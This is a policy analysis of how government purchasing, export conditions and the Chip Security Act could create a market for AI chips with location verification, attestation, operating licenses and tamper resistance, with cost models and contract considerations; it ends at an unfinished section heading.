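# Government purchasing as a way to create a market for governable AI chips

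## What the proposal is and where it comes from

A governable AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models whose built-in security features are strong enough for an outside party, such as a regulator or another government, to rely on. The features might show which country the chip is in, prove what software it is running, or stop it from working without a valid key. Chipmakers have little commercial reason to build the stronger versions, since most of the people who would benefit don't buy chips. One suggested remedy is for a government to buy such chips for its own data centers, or require the features in its contracts, until they become standard products. The idea grew out of American work on export controls, where the main proposals do not involve government purchasing.

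That work started from an enforcement problem. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way to track chips after they leave the country. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri recount one reported case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, kept them in a data center there long enough to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. Investigators can need years to expose a shell company created in days. A control inside the chip has the advantage of traveling with it.

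### Whom the features serve

Policy researchers use the term hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) for a feature of a chip or its associated hardware that verifies or limits the chip's use. HEMs are common outside AI. The iPhone uses one to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses another to check remotely that the chips in its data centers haven't been compromised. Prospective buyers of AI chips with HEMs need to know whom each HEM benefits, because that largely determines whether the market will supply it on its own.

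An owner-protecting feature guards the chip owner's data, models or code. The usual example is a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, built one into its H100 data center chip. Companies have a reason to pay for this protection because having a model stolen is costly, and CNAS notes that leading AI developers have been calling for higher security standards.

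An owner-restricting feature lets someone else check or limit what the owner does with the chip. The simplest example is an operating license, a renewable digital key without which the chip stops working or slows down. In the version that the working paper calls offline licensing, the license expires after a certain time or after the chip has counted a certain number of its own operations. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more secure design, in which thousands of small security blocks in each chip check for authorization separately, so an attacker has no single point to defeat.

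Customers do not ask for governable chips, and Nvidia has campaigned against them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." and said Nvidia's chips do not and should not have such features, Windows Central reported. Suspicion alone can reduce sales. Chinese officials reportedly pressed AI firms to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip over security worries, even though Nvidia denied that they had any basis.

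The two kinds of feature use much of the same technology, however. A trusted execution environment supports remote attestation, in which the chip sends a distant party a cryptographically signed report of the firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) or other software it is running. A cloud company can use that report to reassure a customer, and a regulator can use it to check on the cloud company. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri expect research on one use to help the other, because both face much the same attackers. Ordinary commercial demand should therefore pay for part of a governable chip, but it is unlikely to pay for the license or for protection against the chip's own owner.

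Location verification restricts the owner only lightly. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after *t* seconds is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the method is hard to cheat. A smuggler can unplug the chip, but it then stops confirming its position, and investigators know which chip to look into. Researchers whom CNAS cites thought a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to implement.

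All of these features fail if the owner can open the chip and interfere with them. A tamper-evident chip keeps lasting traces of physical interference, while a tamper-resistant one makes interference difficult. Commercial AI chips were weak on this point in 2024. According to the working paper that year, the H100's protections could not withstand an attacker with physical access, which an owner always has. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the same weakness as an open challenge and considers attackers as capable as states.

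### The 2024 report and its incentive

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in January 2024, gives an early and detailed design for such a chip. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date and, where the rules require a license, that the chip holds a current one. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip. The update requirement matters as much as the license because it stops owners from running old firmware with known security holes. Adding remote attestation would let a chip's user prove facts such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over the data or the model.

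Aarne, Fist and Withers expect this to happen in stages, with the level of security matched to whether a setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Chipmakers could first send exported chips a firmware update that adds an early operating license tied to the terms of the export license. Tamper-evidence would come next, and would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less.

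Commercial chips already have much of what is needed, so they see physical security as the main technical difficulty. They estimate that leading firms could solve it in as little as 18 months of demanding work, and in at most 4 years. That estimate counts from when the firms commit to the work, so it doesn't imply a delivery date. It also comes from a think tank, not the companies that would do the engineering, which is a reason to treat the lower figure with some care.

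To get chip firms to start adding security features, the published summary of the report recommends that the Commerce Department use "advance export market commitments". The government would promise firms future access to foreign markets if their products carry a specified set of security features. For example, it might agree not to extend export controls to new countries, or it might relax its presumption against licenses for lower-risk customers in China. Aarne, Fist and Withers see it as an advantage that this requires no public money. The firms' reward is revenue they would otherwise lose to export restrictions.

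In its press release for *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS (2024) says that the Commerce Department should use "advance market commitments", which leaves a word out of the report's own term. The partner institute, IAPS, repeats the shortened phrase on its page for the report. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or to subsidize purchases of, a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set specification, as governments have done for vaccines. *Secure, Governable Chips* borrowed the name for a different instrument and explains the origin in a note. Someone who read only the press release would think the report wanted the government to guarantee a market for the chips, but none of the six recommendations in its summary asks for that.

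The later working paper calls for public research funding, through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and for export policy to provide the commercial motive. The purchasing idea seems to have no founding paper of its own. Anyone designing a purchase is therefore adapting an argument made for other policy tools, and has to check which parts of it still hold.

### Three levers

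Governments have three main ways to get chipmakers to add features that customers will not pay for. These ways differ in who bears the cost, which chips they cover and what legal authority they need.

| Lever | Who pays | Which chips it covers | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchase | Taxpayers, through the price of the chips | Chips that the government buys or that its contracts specify, including chips that never leave the country | A budget and ordinary contracting powers |
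| Export access conditional on security features | Chip firms, which fund development and recover it from foreign sales | Exported chips, in markets where restrictions apply or threaten | Existing export control law |
| Legal mandate | Chip firms and, through prices, their customers | Whatever the statute names; in the Chip Security Act, chips sent to or moved within foreign countries | New legislation |

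The working paper gives a simple version of the second lever. For exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, the Commerce Department would presume that a license should be granted if the chips had secure location verification and denied if they did not.

Burga developed this into draft rule text in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The export rule of January 2025 allowed a firm in a partly restricted country to receive up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent each year without a license, about $42.5 million worth. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in the less trusted of those countries, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. A chipmaker could earn the certification by showing either that officials can continually verify that a chip has not gone somewhere forbidden, or that the chip loses much of its value for barred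 uses such as training certain powerful models. Both kinds of chip would have to be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and costly to defeat, for example because the cost of removing the protection rises with the number of chips. Certification based on location would open 60 days after publication, and certification based on use would open after 10 months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, is short of money and staff, so the draft puts the burden of proof on the chipmaker. The bureau's approval would cover a whole chip model and could be revoked. Burga cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal authority and a 2016 rule as a precedent. That rule exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard, and some advertise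 this.

Burga's caps belong to the 2025 rule, but the method could work with other rules. Its weakness is that chipmakers will invest in security to reach a foreign market only if they have no cheaper way to reach it, and Washington has accepted other forms of payment. Windows Central reported that the Trump administration made a deal with Nvidia and AMD under which the companies pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales. A firm that can buy access this way has less reason to invest in security. The proposals also disagree about access to China, the largest reward. The 2024 report leaves room for easier sales to some Chinese customers, while Burga rules out China altogether because a determined state might circumvent the features.

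Burga also explains why the government should not just order chipmakers to secure every chip they export. A blanket order could force them to install mechanisms that are not yet commercially viable. Location verification is the exception, since it can run on functions the chips already have. Congress has chosen to legislate on location.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The House bill would have required chipmakers to include location technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. According to the passages quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip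 Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or are transferred within one. But the definition of a mechanism includes periodic on-site audits and inventories, and the department chooses which mechanism to require, so the mandate could take full effect without any change to the chips.

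It would not introduce operating licenses either, if the final version resembles an earlier draft. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, that draft avoided any language suggesting mandatory kill switches and put off performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put the act and two other export control measures into the annual defense bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has an unusually good chance of becoming law. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).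 He was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On December 4 the measures were still not law, and the text of the defense package was due within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the bill still allows the choice offered in the March text.

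The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). This is one lawmaker's account, and he supports the bill. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests to confirm his account (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026).

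Location checks look feasible, and under enough political pressure the industry is beginning to supply them. The CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. This evidence does not cover operating licenses or resistance to tampering, where the technical work is harder and the commercial motive weaker. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a license to be verified before an advanced chip could connect.

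### What a purchase could add

Export conditions and the Chip Security Act apply only to chips abroad, so they don't cover a chip that an American company buys and runs in Virginia. That gap hardly matters for catching smugglers, but it matters a great deal for the later uses that Aarne, Fist and Withers had in mind, such as credible reporting of very large training runs and verification of international agreements. A country that wants to prove something about its own data centers needs governable chips at home. A purchasing contract can specify the features for these domestic chips without a new statute. Foster's licensing bill might cover them too, but Foster has not yet introduced it.

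A purchase would also give the features a first real deployment. Trade associations have argued that location verification must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody will deploy the technology on that scale until somebody requires it. A government data center would be a much smaller deployment, but with real users it would show how often a valid license fails to renew, how much the security module slows the chips, and whether operators can tolerate forced updates. The CNAS report calls for substantial testing before anyone relies on these mechanisms in hostile settings, and a guarded public facility would be a lower-risk place to start. Because that setting isn't hostile, however, years of smooth operation there would provide little evidence of how the chips would fare with an owner who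 wanted to break them.

When a government owns the chips, a feature that restricts the owner restricts the government, and the agency running the chips may see only a new way for them to fail. The feature is useful if a contractor operates the chips and the government wants to check on the contractor, or if the government wants to prove something to its allies. Without a second party like these, the agency has good reason to leave the feature off.

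Government purchasing would do the most good by funding features that other policies are not delivering. Location checks are arriving anyway, so a purchase that required only those would mostly pay for something Nvidia already requires of some customers. Tamper resistance and operating licenses need new engineering, and a chipmaker has to value the order enough to do that work. Governments have not always been such valued customers. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) lists small volumes, long timelines and complex procurement among the department's drawbacks as a chip buyer, while the industry concentrates on lucrative consumer markets.

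## How large a purchase must be, and what form it can take

Location verification would add little to the cost of a purchase. A software-only version would cost less than $1 million, which an order of 8,000 chips could cover for under $125 a chip. Tamper resistance and secure operating licenses cost far more, because they require redesigning the chip or its packaging, paying experts to attack it, and building a system to issue and protect keys.

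That work would cost roughly $27 million to $72 million, before any spending on test chips, if it took sixty engineers at $300,000 a year each the 18 months to 4 years that Aarne, Fist and Withers allowed for physical security. The team size and salary are guesses, so $50 million, about the middle of that range, is an illustrative figure rather than an estimate.

### What the government has to pay

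Suppose a chipmaker builds a governable version for the government alone. It spends a fixed amount *F* on development and an extra *c* on each chip. The government buys *Qg* chips and pays a premium of *s* on each. The chipmaker breaks even when

(*s* − *c*)*Qg* ≥ *F*.

The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets aside £150 million, or about $200 million, for an advance market commitment (AMC) on AI chips. That would buy 8,000 chips at $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Burga's figures. If *F* in the formula above is $50 million, the government has to pay $6,250 per chip on top of the feature's unit cost. Larger orders quickly reduce this extra amount.

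| Spending on chips | Chips at $25,000 | Premium per chip, net of unit cost | Premium as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (the British AMC) | 8,000 | $6,250 | 25% |
| $533 million (all the specialized chips in the British plan) | about 21,300 | about $2,340 | 9% |
| $2.5 billion | 100,000 | $500 | 2% |

The last column is *F* divided by what the government spends on chips, so it doesn't depend on the price of a chip. This is useful because prices differ between generations and large buyers negotiate their own. If an agency with a fixed budget of $200 million spends $50 million on the feature, it gets 6,000 chips instead of 8,000, and researchers wait noticeably longer for computer time.

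Splitting an order among suppliers greatly increases the share spent on development. If three companies share $200 million equally and each has to spend $50 million developing its own version, development uses three quarters of the money. Competition can therefore multiply the fixed cost, although it usually benefits a public buyer. The government could avoid this by paying once for a security design that all the suppliers may use.

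For the largest chipmakers, the main cost of adding a governance feature may be delayed sales rather than engineers' pay. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, or roughly $560 million a day. A feature that delayed its main product by a week could postpone almost $4 billion of sales. Most of those sales would probably come later, but a $200 million order, equal to about nine hours of revenue, is poor compensation for the risk. The same order would be much more attractive to a start-up without any customers.

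### Whether private buyers get the feature too

A special version for the government leaves every other data center as it was. For the feature to become standard, the chipmaker has to prefer putting it in all its chips to keeping a second design without it. Let *Qp* be the number of chips that private customers buy, *v* the amount they would pay for the feature, and *D* the cost of keeping the second design. Once the government version exists, the feature spreads only if

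*D* > (*c* − *v*)*Qp*.

The value *v* can be negative, since a customer may want a discount on a chip that somebody else can switch off. If the feature costs $20 per chip and private customers want $30 off, the chipmaker loses $50 of profit on each private chip. That comes to $250 million on 5 million private chips, so the chipmaker would give up the second design only if it cost more than that. These numbers are illustrative, but 5 million chips a year is a plausible volume. Nvidia's revenue in that one quarter was equivalent to sales of about 2 million chips at $25,000 each, although the revenue figure includes networking equipment and newer chips cost more.

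The size of the government's order, *Qg*, does not appear in this second condition, so a bigger order gets the feature built but doesn't by itself make it spread. For the feature to spread, the purchase has to change one of the other terms. It might lower *c* through production experience, or raise *v* by showing banks or hospitals that the chips work and protect their data. Neither effect is certain, and a badly run deployment would lower *v*.

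A government also can't count on *D* being large. Chipmakers often manufacture one design and disable parts of it to create cheaper or restricted models. If they can turn off a license check in the same way, a second version costs almost nothing, and private customers receive chips with the check built in but turned off. This is still useful because a later law could have the check switched on without waiting for a new generation of chips. But customers may anticipate this and ask for their discount anyway. Tamper-resistant packaging is harder to leave out cheaply if it requires a separate assembly process.

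Features that private buyers value slightly more than their unit cost are the best candidates for a public purchase. If *v* is greater than *c*, the feature spreads once someone has paid to develop it. The industry would pay for that itself if (*v* − *c*)*Qp* were at least *F*. With *F* at $50 million and 5 million private chips, the benefit would have to exceed the unit cost by at least $10 a chip. If the margin is positive but below $10, the feature reaches every buyer only if a public purchase pays for its development. This narrow range favors features that protect the chip's owner and that an outside party can also use, such as remote attestation, and is unlikely to include a pure off-switch.

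Public demand is too small to change these results by volume alone. An order of 8,000 chips is 0.16% of 5 million. Even within Britain, the government's share seems to be a few percent. DSIT counts over £1 billion of public investment in the AI Research Resource, the national pool of free computing for researchers, small companies and public bodies, against £28 billion of confirmed private investment in its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centers. Both figures include buildings and power as well as chips, so the comparison is rough. The largest buyers of AI chips are cloud companies, and a government that wants volume has to work through them or with other governments.

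### What an advance market commitment adds

An AMC addresses a bargaining problem that the formulas leave out. Suppose a chipmaker has spent its $50 million on a version that only one government wants. The government can now offer barely more than the unit cost, and the chipmaker will do better to accept than to sell nothing. A company that expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, will not spend the $50 million in the first place. If the government commits in advance to pay the premium *s* on chips that meet a specification, it can't lower its offer afterward.

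Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder built a formal model of purchase commitments in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), they reviewed the best-known example, in which five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries. Suppliers agreed to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and the donors' fund topped up the payment to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. A supplier that promised a given share of the target of 200 million doses a year could earn the same share of the fund, so a company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn 15%, or $225 million.

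Three vaccines came onto the market and more than 150 million children received one. Kremer, Levin and Snyder cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. The AMC's contribution to these results is disputed. GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, had vaccines in late development before the program began and expected to sell them in rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the money largely subsidized two profitable companies and would have done more good helping cheaper manufacturers enter the market. Serum Institute of India, the third supplier, qualified only about a decade after the launch.

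Defenders of the program can reply that it sped up vaccination. Kremer, Levin and Snyder compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no AMC, and find that pneumococcal coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter. It does make it fairly likely that the AMC sped up production of vaccines that were nearly ready, but it provides hardly any evidence that an AMC can bring about an invention.

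Their model also implies that a good design depends on how far along the product is. For a product close to market, the contract should tie payment to production capacity, as the vaccine program did. For a distant one, the reward has to cover research that might fail. Governable chips require both kinds of work. Commercial products already offer remote attestation, but none can resist a state that owns the chip and can attack it in a laboratory. A single premium for a chip with both features would probably overpay for attestation and underpay for that resistance.

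Sales in rich countries could repay the research on a pneumococcal vaccine, leaving donors to pay mainly for extra supply. AI chips have no similar group of richer customers who would pay for a feature that restricts the chip's owner, so the public premium would have to cover nearly all the development cost. A new generation of AI chips also arrives every year or two, so a ten-year promise on one product would make little sense, and the commitment would have to apply to the feature across generations.

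### Britain's commitment

Britain is already using an AMC to buy AI chips, though for reasons of industrial policy. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) promised up to £100 million for high-performance chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence, once companies reached a performance benchmark. He wanted to give British start-ups an early customer. According to Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the government modeled the promise on its purchases of COVID vaccines, and Liz Kendall, who heads his department, acknowledged that the sum "sounds small".

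The June 2026 plan raised it to £150 million, as part of a £750 million budget for a new AI Research Resource supercomputer. A further £250 million will buy specialized chips in a later round. The remaining £350 million is for the data center, its infrastructure and hardware from established vendors, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to institutions that might host the machine.

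The UK government's advance market commitment (AMC) tests chips for speed. According to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the AMC will buy hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". The chips are for inference, which means running AI models after training. None of the government's public descriptions of the test mentions location checks, attestation, licenses or tamper resistance, though the tender may contain security terms.

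DSIT planned to award the money in the summer, but the announcement came on December 7. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, received contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that the announcement included neither the split between the companies nor a delivery timetable. The hardware should go live in early 2028. Because the program has chosen its three suppliers, it now looks more like an advance order than like the vaccine fund, which a company could still join years later.

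DSIT has a separate, much smaller budget for security, with £18 million going to a Hardware Security R&D Programme that has memory security as one focus. The plan praises CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against memory errors into the processor. This work protects the chip's owner and is separate from the AMC. The supercomputer's host will also have to meet security standards, including ISO 27001 certification by December 2028, but those cover the site and its staff. At the exchange rate used above, £18 million is $24 million, about half the illustrative cost of a governable design. Spending it on one shared design would achieve more than dividing a premium among three suppliers.

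The planned machine would suit a trial of governable chips. DSIT will decide who may use it and for what, while a separate institution runs it, so officials could use remote attestation to check on the operator. Fractile's chief executive expects the users to include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, and its staff could try to break the chips' governance features.

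The first round probably leaves too little time to add physical security, because early 2028 is little more than a year after the contracts and even the optimistic estimate was 18 months. The second phase should go live in the financial year 2029/30, between 28 and 39 months after the December award. That falls within the estimated range, provided that suppliers learn of the requirement soon. Start-ups may need longer than the leading firms that Aarne, Fist and Withers had in mind, although a company still designing its chip can add security more cheaply than one that has finished.

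Government money matters less to these companies than it did a year ago. In November 2026, Fractile raised more than £500 million, over three times the whole AMC, in a round that included public investment bodies (EconoTimes, *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million*, 2026). A public order would still give Fractile a working installation to show other customers, but the installation would be a poor demonstration if it included a governance feature those customers disliked.

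### Other ways to buy

An AMC is the most elaborate of several forms, and for many features a simpler one will do.

| Form | What the government offers | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | A premium on any product that meets a specification | Features that need new engineering | Officials must write the test years ahead |
| Direct order | A contract for a particular product | Features that are nearly ready | One order carries the whole fixed cost |
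| Shared order | Joint demand from several agencies or allies | Features with a high fixed cost | Buyers must agree on a specification and on who holds the keys |
| Preference in scoring | Extra points in an ordinary tender | Cheap features | A bidder without the feature can still win |
| Condition in cloud contracts | Business for providers that use such chips | Features that work across large fleets | A provider can keep a small separate fleet for the government |

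A direct order requires officials to choose a design, and they may lack the expertise to do so. According to notes from an industry meeting held by the trade association techUK (2026), the government lacks the technical depth to choose hardware architectures. Officials need less of this knowledge at the start of an AMC, because they specify a result and leave the design to suppliers, but they still need it later to judge whether a chip meets the specification.

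Scoring preferences are easy to introduce. British procurement decisions already rest on "value for money, security and performance requirements", according to a ministerial answer to UK Parliament (2026), so awarding points for a security feature would need no new principle. The effect depends on how many points the feature earns. Suppose a tender gives 50 points to the cheapest bid and fewer to the others in proportion to price. If the feature earns 5 points, a bidder that has it can charge 11% more than an otherwise equal rival and still tie. On a $200 million order that is $22 million, well short of the $50 million in the example. Ten points would allow 25%, or just enough to reach $50 million. Even then, a company that has to develop the feature before it knows the result will discount the reward by its chance of losing.

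A government can use cloud contracts to set conditions on chips it doesn't own. DSIT describes its National Cloud Infrastructure Programme as worth several billion pounds, far more than the AMC, though only part of that will go on AI chips. In a separate notice, for cloud computing within the AI Research Resource, DSIT expects a single supplier to manage subcontracts with a range of cloud providers. This would complicate a condition on chips, because the supplier would have to pass it on to each provider. If a provider found it simpler to run one kind of chip everywhere, the condition would spread the feature to private customers as well. The cost of running a second fleet would then take the place of *D* in the model. That cost is low for a provider that already keeps separate facilities for governments.

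Shared orders spread the fixed cost over more chips. To bring the premium down to 2%, buyers would need to spend $2.5 billion together, more than twelve times the British AMC. Allies might manage that for ordinary chips, but for governable ones they would first have to agree on who can switch the chips off. Governments are buying their own computers partly to avoid depending on another country for access. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes how British firms lost a leading AI model overnight because of a decision in another country, and concludes that with AI rented from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". Allies jointly buying chips with operating licenses would need to ensure that no single member could refuse to renew another's license. Attestation and tamper-evidence are less of a problem, because they let an ally check a chip without being able to stop it.

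## What the contract must require, and how to test it

### Choosing the purpose

An agency that buys AI chips for its own work wants to keep its data and models from leaking, as any owner does, but it gains little from an operating license. Governments also have more secrets than most owners, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that features that report on a chip's use could give spies a new way into military systems. The official drafting the contract must therefore first decide whether the purchase should protect the agency, let an outsider check on it, or do both.

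CNAS's 2024 working paper lists hardware security features, such as security modules and protective enclosures, separately from the governance mechanisms that depend on them, such as metering and licensing. The security features benefit the chip's owner as well as supporting governance, while most of the governance mechanisms offer the owner very little.

| Part | What the owner gains | What an outside party gains |
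|---|---|---|
| Security module | Protection against altered or outdated firmware | Confidence that the other features still work |
| Remote attestation | A check on the contractor that runs the machine | Proof of which firmware the chip runs |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-resistant enclosure | Protection against thieves and disloyal staff | Protection against the owner |
| Protected usage meter | Reliable billing records, at most | A measure of how much computing the owner did |
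| Limit on links between chips | Nothing | A cap on the size of a training cluster |
| Operating license | Some protection if thieves take the chips | Control over whether the chip keeps working |

One argument for a modest purchase is that the security features share much of their technology with governance features, so buying them now would make governance easier to add later. A license check needs a public key in memory that nobody can alter, a unique number for each chip and a record that stops the owner from reusing old licenses. A security module already performs similar functions for firmware. Licensing would still need a trustworthy meter or clock, and a way to slow the chip down.

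The argument is weaker on physical protection. Security meant to protect a chip's owner doesn't have to defend against the owner, so it can leave the settings open to the owner's administrators and rely on guards and locked doors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the H100, which already counts its own operations. Its counters exist for debugging and are open to firmware, so they would be a poor way to meter an owner who wanted to cheat.

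The threat from insiders narrows this gap. An agency with valuable models has to worry about a technician who can open a server, and CNAS counts such people among the attackers that current chips can't stop. A contract that names the machine's operator as a possible attacker would therefore pay for much of the hardening that governance needs, while one that requires protection only against outsiders will probably buy little more than a security module.

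### Choosing the attacker

CNAS's 2024 report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are detected. A reputable cloud company under contract fits the first description, a rival government that has accepted inspections fits the second, and a government using smuggled chips fits the third.

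Firmware controls, attestation and ordinary penalties should be enough in the minimal setting. The covert setting calls for tamper-evidence, because an attacker who fears discovery doesn't have to find the chip impossible to open. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

*pL* > *G*,

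where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what the cheater loses when caught, and *G* is the expected gain.

Suppose an operator would gain $10 million by tampering with 80 chips in a machine of 8,000, and would lose $100 million in canceled contracts if inspectors found out. To deter tampering, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. Inspectors who examine 11 chips at random have slightly more than a 10% chance of picking at least one of the 80, and examining 300 raises that chance to about 95%. This assumes that tampering always leaves traces that an inspector notices. A purchasing contract can also increase the operator's loss if caught, for instance by barring a cheater from future orders.

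Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that tamper-evidence is the right standard for governance hardware generally. That seems right for a public machine in a guarded building, but tamper-evidence gives no protection against an owner who refuses inspections or expects to gain more than any penalty could take away.

The openly adversarial setting needs technology that is not yet on the market. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms for readiness. Physical inspection is usable now and software-based location checks are nearly ready, but protected meters and hardware off-switches still need research. An agency that requires either of these is paying for development and should set its budget and delivery date accordingly.

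### Goals or designs

A contract can state a goal, such as letting an outside verifier establish which firmware each chip runs, or prescribe a design, such as a particular security module inside the chip. Stating a goal lets suppliers choose easier designs. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor next to the AI chip, which would probably be much easier than redesigning the chip to be equally secure and might take only a couple of years. A contract that required a module inside the chip would rule out this option.

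If a contract sets goals, officials have to judge whether a product meets them. Ansari compares two designs for secure metering. The off-switch design uses thousands of security blocks, which would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors but have no single enclosure to protect them all. The other design puts one processor in a sealed enclosure beside the chip. That processor is easier to harden, but all the chip's traffic would have to pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. A requirement to "resist tampering by the owner" would allow both designs and give officials no way to rank them.

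Speed is easy to test by checking whether a chip finishes a job in the allotted time. Resistance to attack is harder to test, since a failed attack shows only that particular people with a particular budget could not break the chip. Officials can reduce the problem by stating what the feature must achieve and prescribing the interfaces exactly. If every supplier uses the same format for attestation reports, one verifier can read them all. This approach also avoids tying the contract to Nvidia's current products while Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are designing their own chips. It is less clear whether suppliers should also share the security design behind the interface. A shared design is cheaper, but a single flaw would then affect every chip.

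### What existing standards cover

FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, has four levels. Level 1 requires sound cryptography but no special physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 adds a strong casing and erases the keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 detects tampering anywhere on the casing and guards against abnormal operating conditions. Accredited laboratories test products against the standard, so a buyer doesn't have to invent a test procedure.

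A certificate covers only what is inside a boundary the supplier defines. A supplier could put a small Level 3 security processor on an AI chip and leave the meters outside the boundary, so the contract must specify what the boundary encloses. Levels 3 and 4 would also need extensions for high-performance chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps people out must also let heat escape.

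Caliptra is an open design for a small security block that chipmakers can build into their products. It gives the chip an identity, checks firmware at startup and supports attestation. Anyone can study the design, which helps a foreign government that doesn't want to take the chipmaker's word. But Caliptra includes no operating license or usage meter, and its resistance to physical attack depends on how the chipmaker builds it in. Studying the published design also doesn't show whether the factory followed it.

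The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data center hardware standards, runs a review program called S.A.F.E. Approved outside firms examine a product's firmware and report what they find. Each review covers one version of the firmware, so the contract should require another review after any major update. The review mainly checks code, and it can't show how well a chip would withstand an attack by its owner.

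A buyer could reasonably cite Level 3 for the security processor, Caliptra or an equivalent for attestation, and S.A.F.E. for firmware. The contract would still need to cover the rest of the chip, the governance functions and the control of keys. It should also ask for a way to replace obsolete cryptographic methods, which Ansari notes can't be changed if they are fixed in hardware.

### Keys, updates and dormant features

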